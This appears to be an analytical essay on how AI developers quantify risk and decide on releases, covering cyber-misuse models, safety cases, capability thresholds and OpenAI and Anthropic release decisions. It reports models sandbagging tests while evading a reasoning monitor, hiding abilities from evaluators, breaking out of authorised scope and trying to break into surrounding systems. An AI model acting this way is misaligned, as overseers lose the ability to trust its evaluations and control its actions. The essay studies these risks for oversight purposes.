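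Test flights cannot confirm such a low rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, either of which is enough to control it, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is ten times better than the limit. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fluid, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times worse than the limit.

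Shared causes are easy to overlook. In 1989 a fan disk broke in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10, the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, and more than 100 people died. Because such causes can be missed, the 1988 guidance had already added a rule that ignores probability. Designers must assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and show that the aircraft could still land safely.

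A comparable rule for AI might forbid any release in which one failed safeguard could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the developer in the release example puts the chance of danger at 1%, and only a staged release meets this rule. Full release is worth 8.9 and staged release 6.85, so following the rule seems to lose her about 2 units of value. But if there is more than an 11% chance that the true figure is 20%, the average probability of danger rises above 3.2%, and staged release is better even without the rule.

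A single expected-value calculation should include the chance of error from the start, but people who want to release a product are poor judges of how likely their own estimate is to be wrong. It is also much easier for an outside inspector to check whether a second safeguard exists than whether a probability should be 1% or 4%.

### Why estimates are firmer for machines than for AI

Engineers can rarely observe the kind of disaster whose risk they are estimating, but they can study the smaller failures that could lead to it. Hundreds of reactors use similar pumps and valves, so operators know roughly how often these fail, and a plant's blueprints show which combinations of failures would be dangerous. The data have gaps, especially on human error and on failures that share a cause. Nuclear analysts also rely on structured expert judgement.

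AI developers have much less data and no comparable blueprint. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that training fits billions of internal values to data, so developers can't trace a system's behaviour to parts they designed. Observing a system in the laboratory doesn't reliably show how it will behave elsewhere.

Estimates of misuse also depend on how criminals behave. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, found that attackers reveal little about their failed attempts, that victims often conceal successful ones, and that ransom payments vary widely from year to year. Unlike a valve or other mechanical part, an attacker may well respond to stronger defences by switching to a weaker target.

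The lack of a blueprint for AI models weakens fixed rules too. Touzet and colleagues find that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. An aircraft designer can show that a plane will land with any one hydraulic system disabled, but no AI developer can yet show that a model will never help with an attack, whatever a user types. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on AI systems that developers can prove safe. Until such systems exist, the rules a developer can reliably keep mostly concern what surrounds the model, such as who can use it and how quickly the company can shut it off.

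### Building a model of one kind of misuse

Murray and colleagues begin with a specific scenario, because "AI-assisted cybercrime" is too broad to estimate. They list types of attacker, target and attack, which combine into 560 possible scenarios, and keep those that are realistic, common in the past, or likely to become worse with AI. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small company's network, copies its data, locks the originals and demands a ransom.

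The modellers then split the attack into steps and estimate the probability of each one, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. They take the figures for a world without AI from crime statistics, past cases and security companies' reports, and a specialist reviews them. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they gave one specialist 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though they tested only one reviewer.

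Estimating the effect of AI is harder, because nobody has data linking test scores to the success of real attacks. The modellers rank the tasks in a test by difficulty and choose about five. For each task, they ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system would be to complete a particular step of an attack if that task were the hardest the system could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers.

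The table shows how the answers for the ransom scenario might fit together. All the figures are invented.

| Input | Without AI | AI that solves a middling test task | AI that solves the hardest test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of then taking control of it | 50% | 60% | 75% |
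| Chance of then copying and locking the data | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 | $750,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $45 million | $146 million | $648 million |

With the middling AI, no input rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than triples because the increases multiply. The last step's chance of success stays at 90% because Murray and colleagues don't ask experts to re-estimate a step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time. AI could improve such a step only slightly, and the experts' time is scarce. The real model of this scenario has ten inputs and five tasks for each, so every expert makes 50 estimates in each round.

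The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation in which each run takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so that a pessimist's figures aren't mixed with an optimist's. The spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage. It doesn't show how much the damage could vary from year to year, so a single year could be far worse than anything in the spread.

### What the published models found

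Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs to espionage by states. They compared a world without AI to one in which attackers had the best systems of October 2025, and to another in which attackers had a hypothetical system that could solve every task in two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The best scores at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. AI has advanced considerably since then, so the results for "current" systems are out of date.

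The 2025 systems increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical system increased it further. The largest increase from the 2025 systems was in amateur phishing, because AI can write personalised messages and collect information about their recipients. AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones. No single one of the four main inputs (the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage) accounted for most of the increase.

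Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransom attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist then checked its answers for implausible values.

Human experts and the language model both gave estimates for only one scenario. In that scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be ten or more times larger. The language model also sometimes predicted less damage from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense because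 that system could solve the easier tasks too.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, the models showed AI reducing the expected damage. The language model argued that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues think part of the reduction came from the way it stated its uncertainty. Their simulation turns each range into a curve whose average is

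(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

Suppose the best guess for the number of groups without AI is 20, with a range from 10 to 90 and an average of 30. If the language model then raises the best guess to 22 for the case with AI, but gives a range of only 18 to 28, the average falls to about 22. The averages would then show AI reducing the number of attackers, even though the best guess went up.

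Other simplifications push the results in different directions. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't respond, so they may overstate the damage. They also don't model rare, very costly attacks separately, which may understate the damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which attacks defenders should prepare for first.

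### Whether experts could simply estimate the total

Because the model has so many uncertain steps, asking experts directly how much damage AI will add might be just as accurate. Murray and colleagues accept much of this objection. An expert estimating whether an attack will succeed can consider every route she knows about, including ones the model omits. When experts estimate small steps instead, they may also have different methods in mind. One may assume the attackers use stolen passwords, while another assumes they exploit a software flaw. Their combined answers could describe an attack that neither expert thinks is realistic.

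They reply that modellers should split a step only while this makes it easier to estimate, and should stop when choosing the smaller steps would add more error than it removes. Splitting the attack also lets modellers match each step to a relevant test and see which step the experts disagree about.

This explains why a detailed model is more useful, but it doesn't show whether its total is more accurate. So far, the checks mostly compare one set of estimates with another, and as Murray and colleagues say, both could be wrong. They plan to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people with cybersecurity tasks. One of their models predicts that ransom attacks per group will rise enough for security companies to notice once AI can solve all of BountyBench. If AI reaches that point and attacks don't rise that much, the model's inputs need revision.

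A developer could also ask the same experts to estimate the total before showing them the model's result, which would take little extra effort. A large gap between the two figures would suggest that the model omits something or that the experts haven't thought through the steps.

### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then using the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think risk estimates are not yet reliable enough for a company to settle a release decision by comparing its estimate directly with a limit. Tests measure a model's capabilities with much less uncertainty.

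In the invented ransom example, suppose a regulator decides that an AI system may add no more than $200 million a year to the expected damage. The middling AI adds $101 million, so it meets the limit without safeguards. The AI that solves the hardest task adds $603 million, so the developer would need safeguards that prevent about two-thirds of that. The developer can therefore make solving that task a capability threshold and prepare the safeguards before any model reaches it. The developer then only has to test whether each new model solves the task.

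This approach still depends on uncertain estimates. If the experts' estimates of the extra damage were ten times too low, the middling AI would add about $1 billion a year in damage and would need safeguards too. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them. Developers would also use expert judgement and general design principles, such as having several independent safeguards.

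Their proposal would still improve on capability thresholds set without an estimate of risk. They found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to serious harm, not how likely that harm was. A company that ignores likelihood may restrict a capability that few people could misuse. It may also unintentionally be much stricter about one danger than another. If it expresses both dangers in expected deaths or dollars, it can apply the same limit to each.

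Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates and companies ask different assessors about different steps. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust her answer to keep the total below the limit.

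Other industries offer only rough guidance on where to set the limit. Many regulators accept a one in a million chance per year that an activity will kill a particular person. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the highest acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. AI may also bring benefits that those industries don't, which could justify a higher limit.

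The limit also needs a clear scope. Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the harm an AI system adds and measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But companies could abuse a rule that counts only added harm. If each assumes that its rivals will soon release equally dangerous systems, each can claim that its own system adds almost nothing, even though together they could add a great deal.

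Some industries set two limits on risk. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the higher limit. If the risk is between the two, the company must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics find this test vague and think it can discourage innovation, but it prevents a company from stopping all safety work as soon as its risk estimate falls below the higher limit.

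Touzet and colleagues suggest using estimates more directly, with developers modeling the risk, independent experts auditing the models, and regulators comparing the results with limits before allowing a release. This would resemble aviation more closely, but it requires estimates that can support a yes-or-no decision, which the cyberattack models can't yet provide. For now, Koessler and colleagues' approach suits the evidence better.

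### Putting numbers on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk model is meant to cover the main ways that harm could happen, and a developer can use its results as evidence in a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a template whose main claim is that releasing an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

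Two further claims support it. The first is that the system would not help people carry out known kinds of attack, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds. Nobody can test a system for attacks that no one has imagined, so the template relies partly on the developer taking the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. The seven days include one to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the system down.

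Barrett and colleagues assess this argument with a method called Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Reviewers first check the logic and look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt part of the argument. If any defeater is unresolved, the main claim counts as unsupported, however high the probabilities elsewhere in the argument. Reviewers wait until after this check to put numbers on what remains.

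Barrett and colleagues apply the numbers only to the seven-day shutdown claim. Its seven components are three claims about detection, updating and shutdown, and four assumptions that connect these claims and their evidence to the conclusion. If the components are independent and each has probability *p*, all seven hold with probability *p*⁷, so *p* must be about 99.3% for the result to reach 95%. With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three claims, and some doubt about the assumptions, the result is only about 20%.

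A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities. Seven components with 0.7% doubt each give a total doubt of about 5%, so both methods require nearly the same confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to reach 99.3% confidence in claims about future events. A complete safety case would have many more components. With 50, each would need to be about 99.9% certain for the whole to reach 95%.

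Assuming independence can make these results too pessimistic. The same staff and budget might support detection, updating and shutdown, so if one works well, the others probably will too. If two claims are each 90% likely and always hold or fail together, the chance that both hold is 90%, not the 81% that multiplying gives. For backup systems, such as the aircraft's hydraulics, assuming independence can make the results too optimistic, because a shared cause makes it more likely that all of them fail. The probability that at least one claim fails can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of failing, so adding the doubts doesn't assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues say it does.

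Developers can also strengthen a safety case by giving several arguments for the same claim. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound. But arguments about AI may fail for the same reason. If there is a 5% chance that the model recognised every test and hid what it could do, two arguments based on those tests can't raise confidence above 95%.

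Even 95% confidence may be too low when the claim is about a catastrophe. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of catastrophe below one in a million, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, they think the chance could be 1%. The overall chance is then about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the claimed limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

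Careful work can also lower the calculated confidence, because a developer who states an assumption that others leave unspoken adds another component to the calculation. Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers correct for this by hand, but their adjustments are subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using these probabilities mainly for less critical systems, which would exclude the AI systems that people worry about most.

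Barrett and colleagues still find the exercise useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first. In their example, raising the probability of one claim from 60% to 90% would increase the overall probability by half, while raising another from 90% to 99% would increase it by only a tenth. They recommend starting with doubts that are likely to prove correct, would matter a lot if they did, and take little work to check.

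They also want people outside the company to look for flaws, because a team trying to show that its system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. When outsiders reviewed the safety case for a missile defence system, they found that the system could launch a missile by accident. One reviewer said they found this partly because they hadn't set out to confirm that the system was safe.

If outside reviewers can't resolve a doubt about whether the developer would notice a new kind of attack within a day, Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the remaining risk. That person would have to judge how likely and how harmful an attack would be without knowing what it might look like. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience in such cases, as Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend.

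## How developers have combined evidence in release decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly base release decisions on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. But they usually describe the risk that remains after safeguards in words such as "low" or "sufficiently minimized", without giving a probability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

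The companies choose which reasons to publish, so outsiders can't see which arguments the leaders rejected, whether anyone dissented, or how much a competitor's release date influenced the decision.

### Precautionary ratings

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. In its system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called the rating precautionary. In February 2026 it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, again without definitive evidence. OpenAI released both with the safeguards it requires for High models, and gave no probability of harm for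 either.

Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to its *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons of mass destruction, so it applied the stricter safeguards it had prepared for models that give such help.

OpenAI still rates biology this way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of four tests of how well GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model, solves laboratory problems. The thresholds come from human experts' scores.

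| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that scientists rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused many of the questions in the third test. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. This raised the score above the threshold, so Astra passed three tests instead of two. OpenAI then rated Astra High as a precaution. It noted that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that studies of people working in real laboratories might change the rating.

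### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Under a "cannot rule out" rule, developers treat a model as above a threshold until tests show that it is below, rather than assuming it is below until tests show otherwise. People who disagree about the probability of danger can still apply this rule together, and quickly.

Taken literally, the rule would apply to every model, because no test can completely rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity, so it must have considered some amount of doubt small enough to ignore, and that amount works like an unwritten probability threshold.

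Two developers could both truthfully say that they restrict any model whose danger they cannot rule out, even if one considers danger ruled out once its probability is below 10% and the other waits until it is below 0.1%. In the release example, if the probability is 9%, the first developer makes a full release worth 0.1 units, although a staged release would be worth 5.65. If the probability is 1%, the second makes a staged release worth 6.85 units, although a full release would be worth 8.9.

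The rule also depends on having tests that a model below the threshold would fail. Once models get nearly everything right, a high score no longer shows which side of the threshold they are on. For this reason, OpenAI has retired the two tests it used for the High cybersecurity threshold. A developer can then accept the stricter rating or look for other evidence that the model is below the threshold.

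When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the next threshold for automating AI research. The company relied on a survey of its own employees instead, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was alarmed by this. Employees who use a model every day know a lot about its weaknesses, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

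### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied the rule to the Critical threshold in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. After a few days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but it did not state a probability.

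OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI gave the attack on Hugging Face as a second reason for stronger safeguards, although Astra had not been involved in the attack. The company also paused some frontier training for two weeks and delayed one large training run until August 28.

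By September 1 OpenAI had enough evidence to drop the "cannot rule out" wording. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newly disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

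OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised the attempt but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version that turned out to lack some protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

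Outside testers reported a more mixed result. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' results, which is reasonable because success is easier to interpret than failure. It still took judgement to conclude from the systems Astra broke into that it could break into "many" such systems.

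OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for a release. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra at least once. OpenAI also blocks dangerous answers with classifiers and bans suspicious accounts, so the chance of real misuse should be much lower, but the refusal rate doesn't show how much lower. Four outside companies tested the safeguards together and found no way round them that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

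To assess harm that the model might cause on its own, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. A result of zero is encouraging but doesn't rule out a low rate. If Astra had made no attempts in 300 runs, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, a high rate for a model that carries out millions of tasks. A week after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

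Some of the evidence was less reassuring. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would succeed.

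OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" standard to Astra's abilities but not to the failure of Astra's safeguards. If OpenAI had required proof that Astra was not hiding anything, it could not have released Astra, given its results. It relied instead on evidence that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break rules, and judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It listed three catastrophes that the safeguards should prevent, including a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system, but gave no probability for any.

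The Safety Advisory Group recommended releasing Astra and OpenAI's leadership approved the release, using an internal report that the system card only summarises. OpenAI released the model on September 3 but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may block legitimate work by mistake. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card for "dots", agents built on the model that run all the time.

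OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had described staying within scope as a strength of GPT-6 Astra. The two models differed in how they behaved, and a capability threshold alone would probably not have separated them, since a successor to a Critical model is likely to be Critical as well.

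### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The company divides dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology into two levels. At CB-1, a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. The model's test results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses would limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts, and released it with the same biological safeguards as other recent models. Anthropic also judged that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling in the speed of the company's research,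 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators including METR tested the model before release, and it had the best results so far on Anthropic's main alignment test. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Someone had to weigh this result against the good ones, and the rating of "low" doesn't show how they did it.

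The CB-2 decision also differs from Anthropic's 2025 decision about Opus 4, when doubt about whether the model had reached a threshold was enough for stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports the company's judgement, held "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2. Anthropic acted on that judgement and kept its existing biological safeguards. Either approach can be defended, but they could lead to different safeguards for the same evidence.

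Comparing each model with the last one saves work, since most of the earlier evidence still applies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, uses this method, comparing the model's alignment risk with that of Claude Fable 5. But small increases in risk can accumulate without any single comparison showing a large change. If each of five models is 20% riskier than the one before, the fifth is about 2.5 times as risky as the model that Anthropic originally assessed.

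### What "low" commits a developer to

Anthropic's ratings for misalignment have changed during 2026. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk of sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible". In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again gave a rating of "very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. On September 1, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests had increased uncertainty.

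These ratings show which models Anthropic considers riskier, and the September change shows that incidents can affect them. But they don't show how much the incidents changed Anthropic's view of the risk. Moving from "very low" to "low" could mean that catastrophe seemed ten times as likely (1% instead of 0.1%) or only twice as likely (2% instead of 1%). The change was not enough to stop a release, since Anthropic released its new model to the public on the day it raised the rating.

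A rating without a number is also hard to prove wrong. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with both a "low" risk and a 20% risk. Even a catastrophe would not prove a "low" rating wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen. Some organisations avoid part of this problem by defining their terms as probability ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" to mean a probability of at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" to mean at most 1%.

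The problem grows when an argument has several steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its rating with eight main claims. One is that models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. Four pieces of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause problems, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. By themselves, two of these lead Anthropic to call such misalignment "unlikely", and the other two lead it to say only "somewhat unlikely".

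If the four were independent and each reduced the odds of misalignment to a third, together they would reduce the odds by a factor of 81. But if several of them relied on models not noticing they were being tested, the reduction would be much smaller. Anthropic lists this possible dependence among the limitations of its argument.

Anthropic also claims that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes "very unlikely" as 10% and "somewhat likely" as 60% would put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at up to 4% (10% × 40%). A reader who instead takes "very unlikely" as 1% would put it at up to 0.4%. If these were the chances of danger in the release example, the first reader would choose a staged release and the second a full one, even though both could accept Anthropic's entire argument.

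A verbal rating would commit a developer to more if the developer said in advance how it would respond to that rating. Anthropic could say, for example, that it would limit a model to internal use if the rating reached "moderate", and list the kinds of incident that would raise the rating to that level. Outsiders could then check whether the company had done what it promised, without anyone needing to agree on a probability.

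### What the EU code and Anthropic's policy require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, requires signatories to estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is. They can express the estimate as a probability, a position on a grid or a word such as "moderate".

The code is stricter about how companies use these estimates. Before making a decision, a company must describe how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced them.

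A company must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what would make that explanation no longer hold, and how the company decided to go ahead. A phrase like "sufficiently minimized" would therefore need a fuller explanation than the public usually gets. But the company still chooses its own risk levels and safety margin, so two companies could follow the code and accept very different risks.

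Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under version 3, it expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, in addition to a system card for each new model. The first report covers the wider risk as well as tests for dangerous abilities. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, the new version relies less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. If a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must discuss how the model changes the conclusions of the last report.

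An overall assessment can include evidence that no threshold covers, such as the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating, but it also gives the company more freedom. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the policy's basic design principle. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new chemical and biological weapons between its last two risk reports. New evidence can be a good reason to change a threshold, but a company that can move its thresholds between releases is less bound by them. The forum essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* makes a related complaint about cybersecurity, where Anthropic had no formal threshold and so could decide case by case.

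Outside review could limit this freedom. Anthropic asked METR to review a trial risk report in 2025, although Anthropic's policy did not yet depend on the result (Anthropic, 2025). METR has also reviewed the misalignment section of the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe this review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future. It published the review on October 20, four weeks after Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

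### Assessing whether decision-makers understand

Even a thorough risk report is little use if the people who approve a release don't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. They think this is becoming less true because companies work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write safety cases. A safety case can now look coherent even if nobody at the company could defend it.

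They propose that companies assess understanding directly, in two stages. A team would first write down why the available understanding is enough for the decision. This document would cover whether the safety argument is logically sound, rests on evidence, and fits with what people know from other sources. It would also list the argument's simplifications and explain why each is "true enough" for the decision. In the release example, one simplification is that a model is either safe or dangerous, with nothing in between.

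The decision-maker would then make a personal statement that she understands enough to decide. It would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the company framed it that way. For each, she would have to show that she can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise her view. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters.

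For a release like Astra's, an assessor might ask an executive what would happen if a model hid its abilities during testing, and which safeguards would still work. The executive might also have to say in advance which test result would make her cancel the release. An executive who had read only a summary would struggle with these questions. The answers would also show outsiders some of the reasoning that a system card leaves out.

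Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. In the first, a fictional robot maker was considering an AI agent that would write code for machines working alongside people, but the agent might secretly pursue its own goals. The second was Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superhuman AI. Barrett and colleagues found that they could apply the method to both, and that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the proposed decision, the system and the safety argument. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

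The proposal would not settle how much risk a decision-maker should accept. An executive could understand every weakness in a safety case and still approve a release because a competitor was about to launch, but it would be harder for her to claim later that she had not known about them. The method could also show that nobody understands a very advanced system well enough to decide about it, which Barrett and colleagues think would be useful to know.

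## How far the answer depends on the choice of model

An executive who understands a risk report still has to choose a model for turning its estimates into a decision. Two models can support opposite choices from the same probability of catastrophe because their builders disagree about whose lives count, how much people gain from being richer, or how to average uncertain inputs. Two researchers have tried to calculate the highest risk of extinction that the benefits of advanced AI could justify, and their answers range from under 2% to 97%.

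### How much risk faster growth could justify

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, a working paper published in a journal in 2024) models an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. A planner who cares about everyone's wellbeing decides how many years to run it. Jones admits that he made up the yearly risk, and he aims to show what the answer depends on rather than to find it.

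The planner should keep running the AI as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six years of consumption at the average of about $40,000 a year. At a yearly risk of 1%, running the AI for another year brings an expected loss worth 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, so the planner should go ahead. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so they would give up more dollars for an extra year of life. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

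How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the value of a year of life rises slowly. The planner should stop only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With a coefficient of 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%, after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the planner should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

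If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is equivalent to 12% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so the planner should never start, whatever the coefficient. For someone with logarithmic utility, raising this invented number by one percentage point changes the answer from running the AI for 40 years to not running it at all.

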